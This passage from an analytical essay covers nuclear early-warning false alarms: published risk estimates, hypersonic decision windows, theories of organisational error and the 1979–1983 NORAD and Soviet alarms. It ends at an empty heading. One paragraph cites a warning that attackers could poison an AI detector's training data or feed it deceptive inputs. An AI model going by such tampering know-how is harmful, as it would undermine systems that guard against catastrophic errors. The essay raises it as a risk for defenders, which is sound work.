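The benefit of a second sensor depends on the two failing independently. If half of the satellite's false alarms also set off a false alarm on the radar, a peacetime warning from both has only a 16 per cent chance of being a real attack. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that two-sensor confirmation does not screen out faults elsewhere in the system, such as the computer chip failure that caused a false American warning in 1980. It also does not screen out events that both sensors would register as an attack, such as the launch of a conventional warhead on a converted nuclear missile.

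### Published estimates of inadvertent war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to put a number on the danger that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to coincide for a system to fail. In the main branch, a serious false alarm occurs, officers take it to the national leader as a probable attack, and the leader launches. Multiplying the yearly rate of such alarms by the chance of each later step gives a yearly rate of war. Since most of the inputs were uncertain, a computer drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges:

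| Input | Range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-level alarms per country per year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms per country per year | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis per year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Cuba in 1962, plus a few lesser alerts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba in 1962 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a top-level false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One known case, in 1995, without a launch |
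| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No known cases |

The average estimate was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis lowered the average to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence of the actual level of risk. The 33 per cent in the table comes from a statistical rule that starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then adds one case of restraint. A president who heard that Russia had attacked when tensions were low would probably show much more restraint than the rule implies. On the other hand, the fault tree omits many ways in which the system could fail. History provides a weak check, because 37 years without such a war rule out only yearly probabilities above about 8 per cent. The alarm data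 are also old, because NORAD stopped releasing its figures in the mid-1980s, and the researchers had to assume that Russian systems behaved like American ones.

The comparisons between policies are more useful, because many of the same errors affect both estimates being compared. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, purely because leaders would have more time. If both secretly took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent.

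Cutting the number of false alarms by a given proportion reduced the modelled risk by a smaller proportion. This happened because Barrett and colleagues used the number of past alarms that officers had not escalated to estimate how readily they would escalate a serious one. Fewer past alarms meant less evidence of restraint, and so a higher estimate. The result is consistent with the Bayesian argument, but it isn't evidence of how officers would react to a more reliable system.

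In the model, a crisis also weakens the two-sensor rule. According to Blair, whom the researchers quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence report. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a report. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule in the worked example, where a satellite alarm in a grave crisis and a satellite alarm with radar confirmation in peacetime give the same probability of 91 per cent. But a crisis lasts for weeks, and the same intelligence would count towards confirming every false alarm in that time. NORAD also considered treating an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

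### Minutes gained and minutes lost

In the same model, even a low-level alarm becomes dangerous in a crisis if it is still unexplained when the leader must decide. If explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average and the leader has w minutes, the chance that it remains unexplained is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes, the middle of the researchers' range, that chance is about 1 per cent for a 15-minute window, 14 per cent for seven minutes and 56 per cent for two. At the average alarm rate of 1977–1983, each country would have about eight low-level alarms during a three-week crisis. The chance that at least one would remain unexplained at the end of its window is about one in nine with 15 minutes and two in three with seven. The formula is based more on mathematical convenience than on data about how long operators take.

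Only the ratio of w to y matters here, so software that halves the time needed to explain an alarm would fully offset a missile that halves the time available. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes the optimistic case that AI could give decision-makers more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data.

Software can save only a limited amount of time. In Blair's launch sequence, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the satellite data. If software did this instantly and nothing else changed, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. Software might also speed up the briefing, but it can't make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. A government may also use the minutes it saves to launch sooner.

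Leaders also have less time to decide when their opponents act faster. SIPRI is concerned that AI in conventional forces will push commanders to react more quickly even if no one puts it into a nuclear system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an extreme version, a "flash war", in which an error in one country's automated defences sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to intervene. This would require several states to let machines return fire without human approval, which is more plausible for drones and air defences than for nuclear weapons. But a conventional war that worsened within minutes would still affect nuclear decisions, because a leader could move from the peacetime column of the table to the crisis column within hours, with little chance to find out why.

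The mere belief that a rival has automated its forces may also raise p. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment, found that threats involving automated nuclear systems made respondents over 13 percentage points more likely to expect Russia to use nuclear weapons by mistake. The respondents were members of the public, so officials may react differently.

### Do hypersonic missiles leave only minutes?

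A hypersonic glide vehicle is carried into space by a rocket, re-enters the atmosphere early and maneuvers as it glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. General John Hyten told the US Senate in 2019 that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, warns that a hypersonic attack may leave only minutes to choose a response. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues that it may soon be impossible to detect an attack, decide how to respond and direct nuclear forces in time.

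The claim that hypersonic gliders are faster than ballistic missiles is mostly wrong. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead launched on the same rocket. The glider takes a shorter path, but air resistance slows it all the way. If it starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second, it loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. At a range of 6,000 kilometres, the glider arrives in 19 minutes and the ballistic warhead in 25. At 8,500 kilometres, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that countries have been able to use for decades, arrives two to four minutes before the glider.

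Critics told Breaking Defense (2021) that the simulation relied on an experimental American glider from a decade earlier, which never completed a full flight test and differs greatly from newer designs. A better glider would presumably lose speed more slowly, but it would still have to fly through air, while a ballistic warhead spends most of its flight in space.

Sources also disagree about whether satellites can track gliders. Tracy and Wright calculated that older American warning satellites could detect the heat of a typical glider for about the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for nearly all of it. The Washington Times (2022) quoted a congressional report in which defence officials called existing ground and space sensors insufficient to detect and track hypersonic weapons. Tracking the glider matters more for working out its target and shooting it down than for the length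 of the decision window, because satellites would detect the launch rocket either way.

Radar is where the defender really loses time. A glider flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars until late in its flight. Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024), in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, worked out the effect for an attack from a Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the American silos at Minot, North Dakota:

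| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar in Greenland detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 23 | 20 |
| Impact | 32 | 29 |
| Time between radar detection and the last moment | 14 | 2 |

(The 14 minutes exceed the seven in Blair's sequence mainly because Fetter and colleagues let the president decide as late as minute 23, six minutes after Blair's deadline.)

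The decision window can shrink to less than ten minutes, but only for a president who insists on radar confirmation and on launching before impact. The route considered was the most favourable for radar detection, and others would leave even less time. However, Russia or China would need hundreds of gliders to threaten all 400 American silos, and American submarines would survive anyway. Very short windows are not new. For a missile from a nearby submarine, Barrett and colleagues assumed zero to five and a half minutes for an American president and no more than one minute for a Russian one.

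The United States could drop the radar requirement and instead accept two kinds of infrared evidence, the rocket's plume and the heat of the glider. Fetter and colleagues think this might be good enough, since the two signals differ and separate satellites could detect them. The change would recover most of the lost time. But both checks would then depend on infrared sensors and perhaps on the same software, which moves the system closer to the case where agreement between sensors is much weaker evidence than it appears.

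Gliders also make it harder to tell what the attacker is aiming at, so a country may mistake a strike on an airfield for one on its nuclear command posts. But they may help stability in one respect, because they fly too low for the interceptors meant to protect the whole United States. That should make Russia and China more confident that they could retaliate after a first strike.

### How AI detectors fail

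Developers can train a detector on recordings of missile tests and space launches, but no one has recorded a large nuclear attack. The most dangerous false alarms are almost as rare. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. For both, developers have to rely heavily on simulations, which contain only the situations somebody thought to include.

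The same scarcity makes a claimed improvement hard to verify. Operators would have to watch a system for about 820 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that it gives false alarms on no more than one day in 100,000. Engineers can test it much faster on simulated or recorded data, but their confidence then depends on how closely the data resemble a real crisis.

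**Unfamiliar conditions** are a particular problem because a crisis produces many of them. Rivals disperse their forces, fly more aircraft and perhaps fire conventional missiles. Hayes says warning sensors can pick up heat from jet afterburners as well as from rockets. Procedures may also loosen. The 2011 US instruction that Hayes analysed required operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime, but let a site commander reduce this to one in a crisis.

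Suppose the improved system gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000 in peacetime but on one day in 1,000 in a grave crisis. An officer who relies on the peacetime figure during a crisis will believe that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure is about 50 per cent. This seems more dangerous than the tenfold problem in the original example, because the leader there at least had the right probabilities.

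**Deliberate deception** could cause either a false alarm or a missed attack. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that an attacker could plant hidden flaws in a system by poisoning its training data, or feed it inputs designed to make it misread what its sensors detect. Such tampering could go unnoticed because large models are so complex. A nuclear rival would normally have more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one, since a convincing fake might provoke a launch against its own cities. A terrorist group or a third country might prefer to fake one.

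Misplaced confidence remains a weakness. Generative AI can present false information as fluently as true information, which may make automation bias worse. (A later section covers experiments that measure this bias.) AI may also correctly identify a launch without being able to tell whether it is a threat. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that this judgment requires an understanding of the political and military context, which AI may lack. In Bayesian terms, the software may interpret sensor data well but have no sensible prior estimate of how likely an attack is.

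### Where AI could make warnings safer

Agahi also describes ways AI could help. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, combine the result with other sensor readings, and look for odd patterns that indicate broken equipment. Detecting broken equipment may be the most valuable use, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. The Pentagon and its contractors are already developing some such tools.

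Software that merges sensor readings could also show where they disagree. For example, it could report that a satellite has detected a launch but that a radar which should have detected the missiles by now has not. In the grave-crisis example, this information lowers the probability of attack from 91 to 9 per cent. American warning centres seem to use people for a similar purpose. The 2011 instruction mentions "walkers", and Hayes thinks these are probably staff who move between consoles during an event to look for discrepancies. Software could make such comparisons continuously and without fatigue.

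A fault detector has another advantage over a better launch detector, because it gives an officer a specific reason to doubt a particular alarm. But it may not explain why the equipment failed. Barrett imagines a Russian warning satellite that detects flares near American missile fields moments before orbital debris destroys it. In this scenario, one of Russia's radars has been failing its reliability tests, and no other Russian warning satellite can see the area. AI could immediately tell the operators that the radar is unreliable and that the satellite has stopped transmitting. They would still have to judge whether the satellite had been disabled by accident or by an attack at the start of a war.

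## Theories of how organisations catch or miss errors

When a satellite goes silent, its operators must judge whether it has broken down or been attacked. Their organisation has already decided how to train them, whom they may telephone and what happens to people who raise doubts that turn out to be wrong. Researchers disagree about how far well-run organisations can prevent accidents when the technology is dangerous. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that some organisations run such systems with remarkably few serious accidents.

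### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* explains that four things failed, three of which had failed before, while the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

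Two properties make a system prone to this kind of accident. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly causes the next, with little chance to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot contain it. When a system has both properties, Perrow calls its accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He includes nuclear weapons and military early warning among these systems.

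In systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, it is also hard to decide who should be in control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires local control, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what a strange combination of small faults means. In American nuclear command, the president has to decide within minutes, but the person who suspects a faulty computer chip may be a technician many ranks below.

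### Organisations with few accidents

The Berkeley research began in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork at the American air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian electricity company. According to high-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, organisations are more reliable when leaders put safety first, staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and several people or devices can catch the same error (redundancy). Letting authority pass to whoever is closest to the problem also helps. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

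Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) objected in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are much simpler and more loosely coupled than the systems Perrow worried about. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. A sailor on a carrier also has authority only to stop operations. In an American land-based missile squadron, by contrast, two crews can launch even if the other three refuse.

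Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, also find Perrow too pessimistic. He assumes that people make systems safer mainly by adding backups, which add complexity, but designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. For nuclear forces, loosening would mean steps such as taking missiles off alert or giving up launch on warning, to give people more time to find an error.

### Sagan's test on the American nuclear force

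During the Cold War, the organisations that ran American nuclear weapons seemed to have most of what high-reliability theory recommends, including discipline, money and many layers of backup. They had no accidental nuclear detonations or unauthorised launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives to find out whether good organisation explained this record. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) covers the Cuban missile crisis, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and the military's attempts to learn from its near misses.

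Since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, Sagan could not compare accident rates. He looked at whether safety measures worked as high-reliability theory says they should when something went wrong, and found that they often did not. He gives three reasons in a summary of the research. Extra safety devices made the system more complicated and often introduced hidden common-mode failures. Tight coupling meant that one failure quickly led to others. And the people involved had their own interests to protect, which limited how much they learned from accidents. The Thule bomber is an example of the first problem. It was a backup for checking on the base's warning radar, but if it had crashed onto the radar, the result could have looked like an attack.

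Sagan concludes, without blaming incompetence, that the military did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, given "the inherent limits of organizational safety". *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the passage.

The test favours Perrow but does not settle the matter. A defender of high-reliability theory can count every near miss as a success, because somebody or something prevented a disaster. But a good record can also be largely due to luck. After a leak from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the other conditions that made Bhopal so lethal were absent. Similarly, only the details of each near miss in nuclear warning can show how much procedure and chance contributed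 to the outcome.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of American military accidents involving software, argues that both theories also start too late, because they look at how an organisation runs a system after receiving it. One study of military aviation mishaps put 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because the battery's software lost timing accuracy when it ran for too long. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A warning team that gets its AI from a contractor could inherit the same kind of error, and might not discover it even if its members were well trained and willing to speak up.

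### McDermott's argument about personalist leaders

These theories largely leave out the person who makes the final decision. Rose McDermott, a political psychologist at Brown University, starts with that person in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026). She argues that leaders with few checks on their power choose loyal advisers over competent ones, that this leaves ordinary psychological biases uncorrected, and that new technology makes the result more dangerous.

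**Fewer checks.** This step is partly true by definition. McDermott's evidence that weak checks affect behaviour comes mainly from the political scientist Jessica Weeks, who argued that personalist regimes have no reliable way to restrain a belligerent leader and tend to select people who are more willing to use force. Weeks studied international conflicts in general, so applying her argument to nuclear decisions is an extrapolation.

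The article gives no source for its point about loyalty over competence. McDermott's earlier chapter in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022) relies largely on records from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Saddam greatly overestimated the power of his chemical and biological weapons and believed they had deterred the United States from overthrowing him in 1991. These records are good evidence about one regime, which never built a nuclear weapon.

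**Biases.** Here the evidence is strongest. McDermott discusses four:

| Bias | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | Being more certain than one's accuracy justifies |
| Planning fallacy | Expecting a plan to take less time and cost less than similar plans have |
| Illusion of validity | Trusting a prediction because it fits a coherent story |
| Prominence effect | Letting one value, such as national security, override the others because it is easy to defend |

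In one experiment with simulated wargames, the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. In another experiment, people rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, although the second includes the first. McDermott adds that overconfident people tend to neglect the prior probability of an event. That is a serious mistake during a false alarm, because the low prior probability of an attack is the main reason to doubt a peacetime warning.

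McDermott infers that personalist leaders are more prone to bias. She illustrates this with Vladimir Putin's expectation of a three-day victory in Ukraine, but does not compare personalist leaders with constrained ones. Some of her examples come from democracies. In 1980 President Carter, tired of Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's opposition to a hostage rescue in Iran, held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. So a leader can exclude a dissenter even where institutions are strong, although this is presumably harder and less common.

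**Amplification by technology.** The claim that new technology amplifies the errors of personalist rule is also mostly inference. Few people understand a new technology, so a leader surrounded by loyalists may have nobody who can explain its limits. Uncertainty about how well it works also makes it easier to be optimistic. McDermott cites the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose promoters played down its faults before crashes killed more than 60 people. But American officers and contractors made that mistake, so the case is better evidence that new technology encourages overconfidence than that personalist rule does. She also says that AI reproduces human errors at scale, which is too sweeping. A program that reminded a leader how rare real attacks are would correct a human error, and McDermott thinks AI could help leaders practise with simulations and checklists before a crisis.

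McDermott's 2022 chapter is chiefly about personalist leaders in weak states, such as North Korea. She notes that although Stalin had near-total power over a nuclear-armed country, the enormous Soviet bureaucracy still provided some stability. Applying her argument to a large state whose institutions are weakening requires assuming that losing some checks has a milder version of the effect of having almost none.

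McDermott concludes that technology, bias and personalist rule are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone. This would be true even if their risks only added up. Whether the risks multiply depends on how an organisation's checks against error interact.

### Who can launch if the leader is dead

Leaders also have to decide who may fire the weapons if they cannot give the order themselves. A government has a reason to delegate launch authority in advance if it fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications. Every British prime minister writes a letter that tells submarine commanders what to do if they lose contact with the government. Saddam Hussein appears to have given his commanders advance permission to use chemical weapons if an attack removed his regime.

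A leader who fears disloyalty, such as a coup, wants as few people as possible to be able to use nuclear weapons. Apartheid South Africa kept the two halves of each bomb in separate vaults, and the president had to send orders through two ministers to have a bomb assembled.

In another chapter of Narang and Sagan's edited volume, Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver compared eight states and found that the pattern holds only in part. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all faced a stronger conventional enemy, and all delegated the ability to fire in peacetime or early in a crisis. South Africa and China tightened central control during domestic turmoil. But the threat of a nuclear attack predicted delegation poorly, since China and India kept tight control despite it. Britain kept delegating after the Soviet threat had gone, perhaps out of bureaucratic habit. The comparison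 cannot separate the causes, because there are only eight cases, five competing explanations and a great deal of secrecy.

Pakistan and North Korea have both fears, and both seem to have settled on central control in peacetime with rapid delegation early in a crisis. AI and institutional decline could push other states the same way. If AI makes leaders and their communications easier to find, the case for delegating gets stronger. If leaders also trust their officers less, they will delay delegating until they feel they have no choice. They would then hand over authority when information is worst and there is least time to check it. A leader with both fears might also be tempted by a machine that retaliates automatically, since a machine can't join a coup. This motive is plausible, but the eight cases don't demonstrate it.

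### Three checks and a shared feed

Suppose a false warning has to get past the warning team, the senior officer on duty and an adviser on the call before a leader acts on it, and each of them misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

If faster weapons leave the adviser so little time that the adviser's miss rate triples to three in ten, three errors in 1,000 get through. If the warning team has also lost its experienced analysts and its miss rate triples too, nine in 1,000 get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1). Haste alone adds two errors and staff decline alone adds two, so adding both to the original one would give only five. The other four get through because the two risks multiply when errors missed by one weakened check reach another weakened check.

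The combined effect of haste and staff decline can equal the sum of their separate effects. This happens if both weaken the same check. If that check normally misses one error in ten and each problem adds two more, it misses five in ten. If the other checks together miss one in 100 of the errors that reach them, the number that get through rises from one in 1,000 to five, with each problem adding two.

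The calculation also assumes that the three checks are independent, which AI could change. If all three people rely on one AI feed that merges the sensor data, and one error in 20 convinces all of them, those errors will always get through. The three checks would work as before on the other errors.

| Situation | Errors in 1,000 that get through |
| --- | --- |
| Three sound, independent checks | 1 |
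| Haste triples one miss rate | 3 |
| Staff decline triples another as well | 9 |
| Shared AI feed, checks otherwise sound | 51 |
| Shared AI feed, with haste and staff decline | 59 |
| Shared AI feed, but one sound check uses separate data | 6 |
| The same, but staff decline triples the miss rate of the separate check | 18 |

With the shared feed, haste and staff decline make little difference, because most of the errors that get through come from the common-mode failure, which nobody could have caught. Adding one person with separate data, such as an officer who telephones the radar site, cuts the figure from 51 to 6. The quality of that person's work then matters a great deal, as the last row shows. Institutional decline is therefore most dangerous here if it removes the people who insist on a source outside the feed, or makes them reluctant to contradict the feed.

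The numbers in the three-check calculation are invented, and a real assessment would need measured ones. The calculation is a very small event tree. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that governments assess AI in nuclear command with the event trees and fault trees that regulators use for nuclear power plants. Dulac and colleagues are sceptical of such methods for software, because they work best for parts that fail at random. Software often fails because it does exactly what its designers specified and the specification is wrong, so a second copy makes the same mistake. People can also cause common-mode failures. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all of them.

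### Could AI replace a lost check?

The same arithmetic supports an objection to the pessimistic argument. If a government that has lost good analysts adds an AI check that misses one error in ten, independently of what people miss, the share of errors that get through falls from nine in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, slightly lower than before the decline. Software could also report a discrepancy that an officer would keep quiet about for fear of damaging their career.

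This requires the AI to use different data from the existing checks or fail in different ways, and it requires people to stay alert. Sagan suggested that adding guards to a nuclear site can backfire for three reasons: a guard may turn out to be the threat (a common-mode error), guards may shirk because they rely on their colleagues, and people who feel safer may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error. If an AI check led each of the three people to miss errors twice as often, about seven in 1,000 would get through instead of 0.9, and most of the benefit would be lost. Still, Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan's arguments do not rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, and the same is true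 of AI checks. In this example, slightly fewer errors would get through than with no AI check, even if people became less careful.

There is little evidence from actual nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting where experts discussed how AI tools could reduce nuclear risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities for AI in planning and predictive maintenance but argues that people should keep making the critical decisions. Even if AI improved maintenance, organisations would still need advisers willing to express doubt.

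A leader who fires analysts for raising doubts can just as easily have an AI error-checking system made less sensitive or switched off.

### Tight control and hidden errors

Another objection is that a distrustful leader may make nuclear weapons safer by keeping them locked up. This is probably right about unauthorised use, and Arceneaux also considers tight central control the least dangerous arrangement in a crisis. China has historically worked this way. A political officer oversees the stored warheads and releases them only on orders from the top leadership.

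But tight control does not protect against a leader's own mistakes, and it makes decapitation more effective. If AI increases the fear of decapitation, the leader has a reason to loosen the control that made the weapons safe. Technical locks would reduce the danger, but they are hard to spread to other countries. Pakistan refused American lock technology because it feared that the United States could use it to disable Pakistani weapons. It developed its own locks, which its crews can bypass. Britain also declined the American technology, preferring to trust its officers.

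Strong institutions have made serious errors and hidden them, which is the hardest objection to seeing such institutions as the main protection. Sagan's near misses come from the United States, and many stayed secret for decades. In 2017 the US Navy initially blamed the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* for a collision that killed ten sailors, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Perrow considers it typical for investigators to blame operators first, because new training is cheaper than a new design.

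The example's starting miss rates may therefore be far too low. If each check misses three errors in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through, and tripling one check's miss rate raises that to 81. This is the same proportional increase as before, but a much larger absolute one. So a poor record under strong institutions is no reason to think decline is harmless, unless the checks were already failing together, in which case there was less protection to lose.

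The best evidence would come from comparing how often strong and weak institutions catch their errors, but the records are currently too uneven to do this. Sagan found hidden American near misses because the United States eventually opened some of its archives, while Saddam's tapes became available only after his government fell.

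## False alarms and crises in the historical record

The best-documented false alarms are American, because Congress investigated several of them and the government later released many of the records. For Soviet, Russian, Indian and Pakistani cases, historians depend much more on interviews and on what officials chose to announce.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers by mistake. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that operators could not dismiss the warning at a glance because the screens showed an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and other command posts were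 seeing it too. Those posts were all receiving NORAD's output, so their agreement was little evidence of a real attack.

Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that the turning point came at six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm an attack. In the launch sequence Blair describes, officers would already have been trying to reach the president by then.

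Accounts differ on whether President Carter was nearly told of the alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified documents, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone him when he learned that the warning was false. But a press report from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), says that officials described themselves as sceptical throughout and saw no need to notify top leaders. Brzezinski's story may instead be about an alarm in June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November alarm, according to UPI (2019), and investigators never managed to reproduce the failure. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate $16 million facility.

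A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by continuously sending them attack warnings with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes what happened on June 3. The display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Strategic Air Command's duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from land, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

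Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving data on different attacks. But the alarm lasted about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to Carter. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference called to settle the matter had already set its departure in motion.

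NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts, so its engineers ran the system in the same configuration as on June 3 to find the fault. On June 6 they reproduced the error, and some bomber crews started their engines again. A software patch installed after June 3 to catch the error did not immediately detect it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers dealt with this second alarm without involving senior leaders.

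In both years, institutional procedures did the most to keep false alarms from escalating. They gave duty officers direct sensor data and colleagues elsewhere to telephone, and they reserved irreversible steps for more senior people. NORAD made such checks routinely, holding 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in those 18 months went to the next level, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and none reached the level that includes the president. But one procedure had made matters worse. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. He was not told to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data first, under most conditions, until new instructions were issued after June 1980.

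### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported a missile attack from the United States, eventually showing five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. The computer gave the warning its highest confidence rating. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad.

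Petrov reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack until later. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

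More depended on Petrov than on any one person at NORAD, though how much more is uncertain. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because several more people would have had to believe the report, and the radars would have shown no missiles. But Petrov thought that nobody above him would have contradicted a report of an attack. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave years later.

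Petrov's superiors first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward, but they later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. By his account, the faults he had exposed embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Any colleague who knew how he was treated would have had a reason to report the next alarm up the chain of command.

### Able Archer

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. No sensor failed during it. If the exercise was dangerous, it was because Soviet leaders might have thought it was cover for a real attack.

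The KGB had spent two years asking its stations abroad for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. Officers in London sent alarming reports that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them and they were afraid to express doubt. The KGB also had an early decision-support system, a computer model that scored Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, and a low score counted as a sign of danger. The reports and the model both added to Moscow's fear of an attack.

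During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Germany, advised against raising the American alert in response, partly because he did not know how worried the Soviets might be.

U.S. intelligence reviews disagreed about how dangerous the 1983 Soviet war scare was. A CIA-led estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real risk of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) describes the panel's report, which became public 25 years later. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, has since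 argued that the war scare is largely a myth. There is good evidence that some Soviet units raised their alert level but none that anyone in Moscow considered launching, though the papers that would show it are still closed.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

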